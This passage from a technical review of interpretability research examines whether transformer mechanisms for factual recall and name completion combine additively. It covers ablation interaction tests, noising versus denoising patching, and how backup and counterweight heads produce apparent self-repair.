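| Relation heads | Many answers of the right type | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both of these, favouring the right answer | 27% |
| MLP layers | Many answers of the right type | 30% |

The percentages leave out several components that pushed against the right answer, so they describe the supporting side only.

Subject heads supply facts about the subject regardless of the question. One of them raised "basketball" even for "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The MLP layers' contributions did not depend on the subject. For the Eiffel Tower, the words they raised most included the first tokens of "Niger" and "Burkina Faso". The model's top prediction is "Italy", "France" or "basketball" because the different contributions coincide on that word. Chughtai and colleagues call this *constructive interference*.

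They call the general pattern the *additive motif* and set three conditions for it:

1. Several components each contribute directly and independently to the right answer's logit, and each contribution is positive.
2. The components differ in kind, meaning that they raise noticeably different sets of words.
3. Their contributions reinforce one another on the right answer, even if it is not the top choice of any component alone.

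They illustrate this with a model that has to determine whether a number is divisible by 6. The model could memorise the answers, or it could combine two circuits, one adding 1 to "true" for even numbers and the other adding 1 for multiples of 3, with a fixed bias of 1.5 towards "false". The number 12 then scores +0.5, while 4 and 9 score −0.5 and 5 scores −1.5. Every answer is right, although neither circuit alone detects divisibility by 6.

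The interaction between these two circuits is exactly 0 when measured on the margin between "true" and "false", but +1 when measured on the final answer, because "true" wins only when both circuits fire. The AB detector in Erramilli's compiled programs is similar. A weighted sum could not reproduce its value, but the sum would identify every AB correctly with a cut-off of 1/3. Addition is enough for many tasks that seem to need a logical "and", as long as only the top answer matters.

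Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to learn this design because several shallow circuits are easier to build than one deep one. Converting logits to probabilities also exaggerates differences, so raising the logits of some wrong answers a little does little harm to the model's predictions.

### What the shares can and cannot establish

The evidence for the additive account is that four sizeable contributions favoured different sets of words, and most of the components behind them could not have produced the answer alone. A single group of heads could have supplied nearly the whole logit, or every component could have favoured the same words. The fact that the contributions sum to the logit is not evidence for the additive account, because this is true in any transformer.

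This is a different claim from an interaction of zero. The second condition excludes two identical components, even though their effects may add perfectly. And if the three conditions are read as conditions on what components write, mechanisms can meet all of them even if removing one would make the other write more. The word "independently" in the first condition is meant to rule this out, and only an intervention can test for it.

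In one of several interventions, Chughtai and colleagues patched the outputs of the five most important relation heads from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another. Performance should have dropped if the heads carried information about the subject, but for sports it did not, on average. For countries, the answer's log-probability held up, but the margin fell slightly. The same test on the MLP layers gave a similar result for sports, but for some other relations the MLP outputs did depend on the subject.

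A second experiment cut each mechanism's direct path to the output, one mechanism at a time. The model's loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) rose by between 11% and 714% for every mechanism and every relation tested, which shows that the model's answers rely on all four mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues left later components unchanged to keep compensation out of the measurement, so the experiment can't show whether the mechanisms' total effects add up. To test that, an analyst would have to remove the subject heads and the relation heads separately and together, let later layers respond, and compare the increases in loss.

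Other interventions revealed some dependence between the mechanisms. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model of the same family, one relation head raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head raised the same sports regardless of the player. The head had been reading information about the subject that had already moved into the relation's tokens. So the share attributed to the relation shows which tokens a head read from, but the information in those tokens may have come from elsewhere. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits than the four they found.

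### Later tests of the additive account

The additive account has since become part of the standard explanation of recall. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) attribute recall to several mechanisms that combine additively, and they apply the split by source token to classifiers trained on a model's activations. Because the resulting scores explain the classifiers' decisions, they are not new evidence that the model's own mechanisms add up.

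*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) directly tests total effects. It studies how four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters recall facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Information about the year can reach the last token through the subject's tokens, as part of a representation of "Ronaldo" specific to 2010, or it can reach the last token directly.

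Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year to test the models with both routes open, each one alone, and neither. They measured the margin between the right answer and the answer that would be right for another year. In the Llama, Qwen and Ministral models, the gains from each route alone summed to within 5% of the gain from both together. In the DeepSeek model, the sum fell 7% short, a small but statistically significant positive interaction. These averages could hide larger interactions that cancel out, but on individual prompts the typical discrepancy was only 0.05 to 0.07, compared with a typical joint gain of 0.34 to 0.81.

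They also tested whether the direct route compensates for information lost elsewhere. They replaced the subject's activations with ones that contained no information about the year, then measured how much the direct route contributed. After they corrected for the replacement's own effect, the direct route's contribution had not changed significantly in any model.

This is much better evidence of additivity than a sum of shares, because later layers could change their output in response. However, it concerns a different pair of mechanisms. Both routes carry the same clue, and Niwa and colleagues define them as paths for information, which may run through the same components. A margin between two football clubs also cancels anything that raises all clubs equally, and raising all clubs equally is most of what relation heads and MLP layers did in Pythia-2.8B. The result shows that two routes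 for the year add, but leaves open whether the subject's and the relation's contributions do.

On that question, the same experiments point towards an interaction. At every layer of all four models, changing the relation altered which heads read from the subject far more than changing the year did. Niwa and colleagues then picked out the 10% of heads most sensitive to the relation and removed what these heads took from the subject's last token. The top answer changed on 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for matched random heads. Chughtai and colleagues had found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, and judged them relatively unimportant. In the newer models, the relation seems to help determine which heads extract facts about the subject, as well as contributing directly to the output. Neither study measured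 how large this interaction is in the output.

The two clues also act at different depths. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied the last token's activations from one prompt into another in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The copied relation began to control the answer 10 to 16 layers before the copied subject did. For example, activations from a prompt about Japan's language were copied into a prompt about France's capital. Copying them at middle layers usually produced "French", which applies the new relation to the original subject, while copying them at late layers usually produced "Japanese".

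The output "French" is what we would expect if the model applies the relation to the subject like a function, and also if it only adds separate contributions. Under addition, the patched activations could raise the logits of all languages while later heads raise the logits of everything connected with France, so "French" would receive both increases. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst would have to check whether the later heads extract different facts about France once the relation has changed.

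The importance of each mechanism may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Earlier work, mostly on GPT-style models, had credited early MLP layers with a key role in recall, but in the Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the MLP layers did. The 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% measured in Pythia-2.8B come from one model on 106 prompts, so the mechanisms in other models could contribute in quite different proportions, even if their contributions also add up.

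## Removing two mechanisms separately and together

Direct contributions describe an intact model, so only removals can show whether the total effects of two mechanisms add up.

### The test in four runs

For mechanisms A and B, the procedure is:

1. Run each prompt four times: with the model intact, with A removed, with B removed, and with both removed.
2. For each prompt, calculate the joint-removal excess (the interaction with its sign reversed).
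3. Average the excess over the prompts and calculate a confidence interval.
4. Repeat the test with random sets of components in place of B, matched to B in number and in layers.

The later layers have to recompute their outputs in every run. Otherwise the test compares only direct contributions.

The average excess is the same whether the analyst subtracts before or after averaging, because the calculation only adds and subtracts. The values for individual prompts are still worth keeping, since they show how well the average represents any one prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the heads of the name-completion circuit on 1,000 pairs of prompts. When they restored one head at a time in an otherwise corrupted run, the standard deviation across pairs was larger than the average effect for 22 of the 26 heads. The averages had narrow confidence intervals only because there were so many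 pairs.

An interval can also be too narrow if the prompts resemble one another, because a thousand prompts built from four sentence templates provide fewer than a thousand independent tests. Erramilli therefore used a bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data, and resampled both the sentence templates and the pairs of names.

The random sets are needed as a control because any removal disturbs a model, and the final normalisation alone can produce an excess. Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, built a good control of this kind, although they boosted attention heads instead of removing them. They used 20 random sets, each with the same number of heads as their chosen set and drawn from the same layers. In Gemma3-4B, boosting the chosen heads raised accuracy at recognising emotions from 50.3% to 59.6%, while boosting the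 random sets lowered it to 41.9% on average. In an interaction test, the analyst would compare the excess for A and B with the excess for A and each random set.

### When addition predicts the wrong name

Erramilli ran the four conditions on the three name movers and eight backup name movers of GPT-2 small, using 128 pairs of names. Each head was removed by replacing its output with its average. On the original sentence template, removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the 0.813 expected if the two effects added.

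To show what this means for a prediction, Erramilli supposes that the intact margin is 1.5:

| Run | Margin lost | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 1.5 |
| Name movers removed | 0.463 | 1.037 |
| Backups removed | 0.350 | 1.150 |
| Both removed, as addition predicts | 0.813 | 0.687 |
| Both removed, as measured | 1.869 | −0.369 |

Removing both the name movers and the backups puts the wrong name ahead, whereas the sum of their separate effects would leave the right name ahead. The joint-removal excess is about 1.06, so the interaction is about −1.06. Removing the backups reduces the right name's lead by 0.350 when the name movers are intact and by 1.406 when they have already been removed.

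With the same damage, adding the separate effects would predict the wrong winner for any prompt whose intact margin is between 0.813 and 1.869. Most prompts for this task have larger margins. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56, which would leave the right name ahead by about 1.7 after the joint removal. So on a typical prompt, the additive prediction would be right about the winner but wrong about the size of the damage.

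### What to put in a component's place

These numbers all depend on what replaces the removed output. Erramilli repeated the test on eight kinds of sentence, combining four templates with two name orders. The average excess for name movers and backups was 1.08 when each head's output was replaced with its average, and 1.27 when it was replaced with zeros. The conclusion holds under both replacements, but the excess differs by about a sixth.

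Vaidyanathan and colleagues made a similar comparison on a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They measured the average logit of the endings above 32 minus the average logit of the rest. They removed early MLP layers separately and in pairs, replacing each layer's output either with its average over prompts whose first year ended in 01 or with its value on one such prompt. With averages, removing MLP 1 (counting from 0) lowered the measure by 0.374, removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 0.216. With values from a single prompt, this excess was 0.194. For MLPs 2 and 3, the excess was 0.134 with averages and 0.087 with a single prompt. For each of the six pairs tested, the excess had the same sign under both methods.

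The choice of replacement can matter more. Suppose A normally adds 1 to the margin, and a backup adds 1 only if A's signal drops below 0.5. Replacing A with zero switches the backup on, so removing A alone leaves the margin unchanged and removing both lowers it by 1, an excess of 1. Now suppose A's average output over other prompts is 0.6. Replacing A with this average lowers the margin by 0.4 whether or not the backup is also removed, because 0.6 is too high to switch the backup on. The excess is therefore 0, even though the backup exists.

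Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for most activations, so setting one to zero may give later layers a signal that never occurs in normal use. They consider using the average slightly more principled, though real prompts may never produce that value either. They generally recommend using the value from another prompt, which tends to keep activations closer to normal.

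With that method, the choice of prompt can determine whether a component seems to matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the names in the name-completion prompts with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice. Of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, induction head 5.5 then had the second-largest effect on the margin. When they swapped the two names instead, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26. Swapping Mary and John leaves a repeated name in the same positions, so the output of the heads that detect the repetition changes little.

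Swapping the names also does more than remove a name mover's contribution. In the swapped run, the name mover copies John's name, so patching in its output removes support for Mary and adds support for John. If the head's contribution reverses exactly, the damage is twice what a neutral replacement would cause. An analyst should therefore use the same replacement in all the runs of a test, and be wary of comparing excesses from studies that used different replacements.

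### Noising, denoising and three kinds of gate

Patching from another prompt can also go in either direction. Noising patches activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean run, which shows what is needed to keep the model's answer. Denoising patches clean activations into the corrupted run, which shows what is enough to restore that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the two results can differ.

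In an *AND gate*, a later component produces its output only if it receives both A and B. Noising either one breaks the output, so noising them one at a time finds both. Denoising only one doesn't restore the output, because the other is still corrupted. In an *OR gate*, the later component needs only A or B. Denoising either one restores the output, but noising only one doesn't break it, because the other still works.

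*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the *ADDER gate*, in which A and B contribute independently and testing in either direction identifies both inputs. The table shows ideal versions of the three gates.

| Gate | Output with both, A only, B only, neither | Noising one at a time finds | Denoising one at a time finds | Interaction | Joint-removal excess |
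|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0, 0 | A and B | Neither | +1 | −1 |
| OR | 1, 1, 1, 0 | Neither | A and B | −1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2, 1, 1, 0 | A and B | A and B | 0 | 0 |

Automated searches for circuits mostly use noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. Some test components in turn and leave each one corrupted if this doesn't harm the output. At an OR gate, such a search corrupts A first and leaves it corrupted because the output doesn't change. Corrupting B as well then destroys the output, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Other searches use gradients to estimate the effect of each component with the others intact. According to Chen and colleagues, these searches miss both A and B.

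Chen and colleagues propose searching with both noising and denoising and comparing the results. They search for edges, which are connections from one component's output to a later component's input. They class an edge as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do.

To check these labels on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges leading to the same component and measured the change in KL divergence, repeating this 30 times for each component. For AND gates, removing two edges changed the KL divergence about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge changed it little. For ADDER gates, removing two edges changed it much more than removing one.

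The AND result is the most informative of these, because the sorting didn't guarantee it. The OR result partly follows from the sorting, since an edge counts as OR only if noising it alone has little effect. The ADDER result doesn't show that the effects add exactly, because KL divergence can exaggerate the joint effect of two changes in the same direction.

The labels also depend on the lengths of the two lists. If the noising search returns many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will appear only on the noising list and be mislabelled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore give both lists about the same number of edges. Even so, the mix of gates varied with the search method. One method found about equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while another found far more ADDER edges, so these proportions are weak evidence about the model itself.

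Chen and colleagues found that the type of gate was related to the functions of the heads it connected. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected if the heads are interchangeable copies. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions, which suggests that the heads perform steps that depend on each other. ADDER gates tended to combine a function from an early layer with a different function from a late layer.

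Real mechanisms are rarely as clear-cut as these gates. A backup usually restores only part of what was lost, so noising the main component still does some damage. The four-run test handles such cases better than a search because it returns a number instead of a label.

### One component against the rest of the model

An analyst who patches a single component in both directions has already run the four conditions. A is the component, and B is everything that bypasses it: the residual stream arriving from earlier layers and, if A is an attention head, the other heads in its layer. The four runs are:

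- both: the clean run
- A only: the corrupted run with the component's clean activation
- B only: the clean run with the component's corrupted activation
- neither: the corrupted run

Denoising and noising each compare two of these:

denoising effect = A only − neither

noising effect = both − B only

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives

noising effect − denoising effect = both − A only − B only + neither,

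and the right-hand side is the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore write

noising effect = isolated effect + interaction.

Denoising measures a component's isolated effect, which is its effect while the rest of the model carries corrupted information. Noising measures the component's effect while the rest of the model works normally, so the result also includes all the ways the rest of the model amplifies, duplicates or opposes it. Many studies rank components by their noising effects and treat these as the components' own contributions.

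The two can be very different. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both for every head in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. The ranks in this table run from 1, for the head that helps the right answer most, to 144:

| Head | Role | Isolated effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by isolated effect | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
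| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has by far the largest isolated effect, but a noising study would measure about a ninth of that effect. Head 9.6 is one of the task's main copying heads, but corrupting it in an otherwise clean run raised the margin on average, so noising would rank it among the most harmful heads in the model.

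Denoising is misleading in the opposite way for heads 5.5 and 8.6, which help the name movers avoid copying John. The corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so the name movers still have no Mary to copy when one of these heads is restored. Each head's isolated effect is close to zero, although corrupting either one in a clean run lowers the score by more than 1. An analyst who relied on denoising alone would miss most of the heads that detect the repeated name.

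Denoising measures what the head can do alone, and noising measures what the model loses without it, so neither number is the head's true importance. If the two differ, the difference is the interaction, and reporting it takes no extra computation. But it doesn't identify the other components involved. The −2.281 for head 9.9 measures its interaction with everything that bypasses it. Only removing particular pairs or groups can show which heads make up for its loss or reduce their opposing effect.

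How closely the two rankings agree depends heavily on the corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared them with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural, the correlation was 0.996. For name completion, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

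### Why distant prompts give larger interactions

The difference between prompts follows from a result that Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove for the size of the interaction. Let δ_A be the change in the component's output between the clean and corrupted prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. Let Ψ be the function by which the rest of the network turns the residual stream at that point into a margin. Then

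interaction = δ_Aᵀ H̄ δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_A‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

Here ∇²Ψ is the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives, which measures how sharply Ψ curves, and H̄ is the average of that matrix over the region between the four runs. The interaction is at most the size of the component's change, times the size of the change in what bypasses it, times the strongest curvature in that region.

The interaction is therefore zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unaffected. It is also zero if the later layers respond linearly to the two changes, however large they are. Changing one word of the prompt keeps both δ_A and δ_B small, so noising and denoising nearly agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved six heads step by step from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

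The formula gives an upper bound, and the actual interaction may be far smaller. Strong curvature has no effect if it lies in a direction along which the component and its bypass don't change. The formula also explains why a close pair of prompts is a poor test of whether a model is additive in general, since nearly any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance.

Models compiled with Tracr can be misleading test cases for a related reason. Each of their operations reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between any component and its bypass. A circuit-finding method can do well on such programs even if it can't handle the interactions that are common in GPT-2.

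### Where two signals meet

Curvature comes from the non-linear parts of the network. For example, a neuron might output 0 until its input exceeds 1, and then output the amount above 1. If A and B each add 1 to its input, either alone gives 0 and both together give 1, an interaction of +1. If the neuron instead outputs its input up to a maximum of 1, either alone gives 1 and both together also give 1, an interaction of −1. If A and B feed separate neurons whose outputs add, there is no interaction.

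Attention can make signals interact in the same way. A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so a signal that increases the weight on one token reduces the weight on others. The signals can interact many layers after both mechanisms, or within one of the mechanisms if it takes the other's output as input.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, analyses this for components removed by editing the model's weights. Khemais starts with a prediction that subtracts only what the removed components write directly, then splits its error into two parts. The first part has one term for each affected layer, covering how the rest of the model responds when only that layer's components are removed. The second is a remainder that appears only when components from different layers are removed together. For two layers, this remainder equals the interaction from the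 four-run test. Khemais shows that it depends on a mixed second derivative, which measures how the effect of weakening one component changes as the other weakens.

Khemais also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five name-completion examples and found interactions between components in different layers on three of them. Five examples are too few to say how common these interactions are. The theory also doesn't yet predict their size, because Khemais bounds the response of single attention layers but doesn't chain these bounds through all the layers between two distant components.

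In *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, Shu (2026) tested more directly whether interactions arise where signals meet. The experiments used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and recalling which person has which colour. In each experiment, Shu added two small signals to the model's activations, either at the same token position or at separate ones, then calculated the interaction in the margin from the usual four runs.

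Interactions were larger at shared positions than at separate ones in all 18 comparisons (three models, two tasks and three depths), and every confidence interval excluded zero. But the interactions were tiny: in layer 2 of GPT-2 small, on the agreement task, the typical interaction was about 15 millionths of a margin unit at shared positions and 1 millionth at separate ones. In layer 10, on the colour task, it was 0.23 and 0.01 millionths. The interaction between name movers and backups is around 1 margin unit, tens of thousands of times larger than the largest of these.

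One likely reason is that Shu's signals were only small changes. The curvature formula implies that making both changes ten times smaller makes their interaction a hundred times smaller, if the curvature stays about the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a shared position strengthens interactions, but it can't show how large they would be if someone removed two whole mechanisms. Shu also reports the typical size of the interactions without their sign, so we can't tell from the results whether the signals reinforced each other or overlapped.

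### Boosting two mechanisms instead of removing them

An analyst can also strengthen two mechanisms, separately and together, and measure each gain relative to the unmodified model. If both separate gains are positive, a joint gain larger than their sum means the mechanisms reinforce each other, and a smaller one means they overlap. This avoids the sign reversal that makes removals confusing.

Tang and colleagues did this with two sets of attention heads in Gemma3-4B, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA3-8B. The models had to choose which of ten emotions a conversation expressed. The researchers found one set by patching activations between sentences that differ in an emotional word, such as "delicious" and "rotten", then strengthened these heads' attention to the words they already attended to most. They chose the other set with PASTA, an existing method that selects heads by how much steering them improves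 performance on labelled examples.

They divided the gain from boosting both sets by the sum of the separate gains, so 100% means that the gains add exactly. LLaMA3-8B stood out at first. PASTA raised its accuracy by 6.01 points and the other method raised it by 2.53, but the two together raised it by only 6.21, or 73% of the sum. The PASTA heads in this model were all in early layers, far from the other set. Tang and colleagues then chose PASTA heads in nearby or distant layers for all three models:

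| Model | Average distance in layers | Ratio for accuracy | Ratio for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 1.1 | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.5 | 79.4% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.5 | 118.5% | 112.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.1 | 70.0% | 70.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.3 | 89.0% | 108.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 8.6 | 72.7% | 54.3% |

(F1 here is a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every emotion equal weight.)

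In all three models, gains from nearby layers came closer to adding up, while gains from distant layers overlapped. Tang and colleagues conclude that the distance between the layers is the limiting factor. However, the experiment can't fully separate distance from the choice of heads, because moving the PASTA set to other layers also means boosting different heads, which may do different things.

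The scale is also a problem, because boosts that add exactly in the logits could still give a ratio above or below 100% in accuracy or F1. The scale changed the result for LLaMA3-8B, whose nearby sets overlapped in accuracy but reinforced each other in F1. Measuring the margins for the same examples would give a clearer answer.

Tang and colleagues varied the layer, whereas Shu varied the token position. This may explain why these results seem to conflict with Shu's finding that two signals interacted more when brought together. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and can't read each other's output, but a head ten layers later can read the output of earlier heads. If boosting an early set gives the later heads more emotional information, boosting those later heads may add less. Removing each set alone and both together, while recording what the later heads write, would test this explanation.

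Boosting also can't replace removal, because it pushes mechanisms beyond their normal range. A neuron whose output levels off just above its usual input could respond additively when its inputs weaken but show strong overlap when they grow. Boosting may miss a backup mechanism, because strengthening the main mechanism doesn't trigger the backup.

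## Finding mechanisms that compensate for or oppose each other

When two mechanisms have a positive joint-removal excess, one may back up the other or oppose it. Further tests are needed to tell which.

Suppose A writes 1 to the margin, yet removing A costs only 0.2. One explanation is a backup, B, which writes nothing while A is working and 0.8 once A has gone. Another is a counterweight, C, which writes −0.8 while A is working and nothing once A has gone. These are the resulting margins:

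| A's partner | Intact | Without A | Without the partner | Without both | Joint-removal excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup B | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Counterweight C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Removing A has the same effect in both cases, and the excess is also the same. But B gives the model a second route to the answer, while C only stops counteracting the first route.

### How researchers found self-repair

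Researchers call it *self-repair* when the rest of a model offsets part of the effect of removing a component. Wang and colleagues documented this in the name-completion circuit by removing the three name movers and measuring how much each remaining head then wrote directly to the margin. They listed eight backup name movers and also saw the negative name movers' opposition weaken. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the list came from a 2% threshold, which Wang and colleagues themselves called arbitrary, and that only four of the eight heads behaved much like name movers.

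In a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers instead of heads. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the model's top prediction.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads while models processed ordinary text. They traced part of the self-repair (the model's compensation for the missing head) to the final normalisation and part to a few late MLP neurons, which oppose a head's output and oppose it less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

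These studies all removed a component and then looked for what changed. This method finds other components that respond to the removal, but it does not show whether they back up the removed component or normally oppose it.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned the search for backups into a procedure that needs no list of suspects. They call it *conditional co-ablation*:

1. Run the prompts with the model intact, and again with the known mechanism removed.
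2. Remove each other component from the intact model and measure the size of the change in the output.
3. Remove each component again, this time from the model that has already lost the known mechanism, and measure the size of that change.
4. Subtract the first size from the second, and rank the components by the result.

GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the three name movers, so scoring them takes 283 runs plus the intact run. Pairing every head with each name mover separately would take 567 runs and would miss any effect that appears only when all three name movers are removed.

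If the analyst measures the signed change in the margin, the growth in a component's effect equals its joint-removal excess with the known mechanism. Gong and colleagues instead measure the size of the change across the whole vocabulary, ignoring its direction. This suits a search for backups. In the example above, removing B has no effect at first and a large one later, so B gets a high score. Removing C has the reverse pattern, so C falls to the bottom of the ranking.

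Gong and colleagues tested how well conditional co-ablation recovered the eight documented backup heads. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best of the standard attribution scores, which use only the intact model, reached 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers' removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, gave 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from the subtraction.

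Despite the score of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads in the ranking were documented backups. Some simple measurements of the intact model also did well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96. An analyst can therefore use the intact model to identify likely backups, but only if they already know which heads are the name movers or what those heads do. These measurements also don't show that a head does anything to repair the output.

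Gong and colleagues then tested whether removing other, equally disruptive sets of heads would reveal the same backup heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, size of the shift in output, and depth. When these sets were removed instead of the name movers, the method recovered the backups with an average AUC of 0.40, below chance, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

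To test whether this response repairs the output, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. Freezing the backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Freezing the method's own top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, while freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread.

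However, freezing a component doesn't show whether it is a backup or a counterweight. In the example, once A is removed, freezing the backup B at 0 lowers the margin by 0.8, and so does freezing the counterweight C at −0.8. This may be why freezing some sets with few documented backups lowered the margin even more. The eight heads with the highest attribution scores in the intact model included no documented backups, but freezing them lowered the margin by 1.36.

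The same study compared joint damage with summed damage:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the losses nearly add up. The large excess appears only when both groups are removed, so an analyst who tested the name movers only against each other would find no sign of a backup.

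The heads' direct contributions to the margin show where the repair came from. In the intact model, the name movers contributed 2.52, the backups 0.57, and the other 133 heads together −0.77. Removing the name movers raised the backups' contribution by 1.11, to 1.68, and that of the other heads by 1.17, to 0.39. Slightly more than half of the recovery therefore came from heads outside the documented list, which include the two negative name movers. About two-thirds of these heads' increase was their net opposition falling to zero.

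Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker, because no other circuit has a documented list of backups. In twelve further tests on four groups of heads, Gong and colleagues compared the method's ranking with the loss from freezing each head. The two agreed in direction in eleven tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, they removed four induction heads along with the ten heads that the method ranked highest. In every model, this did more damage than removing the induction heads along with ten random heads, about 6.7 times as much on average. But choosing the ten heads with a gradient-based score from the intact model gave a similar average of 6.9 times.

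### The case for standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is mostly the second arrangement in the example. They say that some components oppose a signal all the time, and that removing the signal ends this opposition, which an observer mistakes for a response to damage.

A single removal cannot test this idea, because it compares only two states of the model. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer "True" or "False" to statements. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer.

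They set the core's activation to

activation = m − λΔ/2,

where m is the midpoint between its values on the two statements and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. The dose, λ, measures how much of the normal signal remains. At λ = 1 the core has its usual value, at 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement.

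At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. They replaced its activation with its value on the other statement, computed with the core at the matching dose, and recorded the loss of margin. They found that

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is positive, the component passes the core's signal on, and the paper calls it a *relay*. If γ is negative, the component's contribution rises as the signal weakens, and the paper calls it a counterweight.

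One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an "own" value of about −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. The formula gives it a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with the core's signal removed, and −0.63 with the signal reversed. Removing the signal therefore raises the margin by 1.16 through this neuron, although the neuron still opposes the right verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, including single neurons and other fixed directions in the weights. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested the predictions at ½ and −½, where the median error was 9% of each component's range. Slopes also tended to be steeper for components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output, so the weights give some indication of the coupling. However, a backup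 would also need such a connection to detect that the main signal has gone.

The count of 68 overstates how precisely the law holds. A component counts if its slope differs reliably from zero, which does not require a perfectly straight response. The two new doses also lay between those used to fit the line, so any smooth curve would have predicted them fairly well, and a quadratic curve predicted them better than the line did. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, where the line no longer fits. The experiment covers one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights strongly raise or lower words related to truth and falsehood. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may differ for other components.

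They also applied the method to name completion in GPT-2 small. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and varied its signal by swapping the two names. Of the ten later heads in the circuit, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127.

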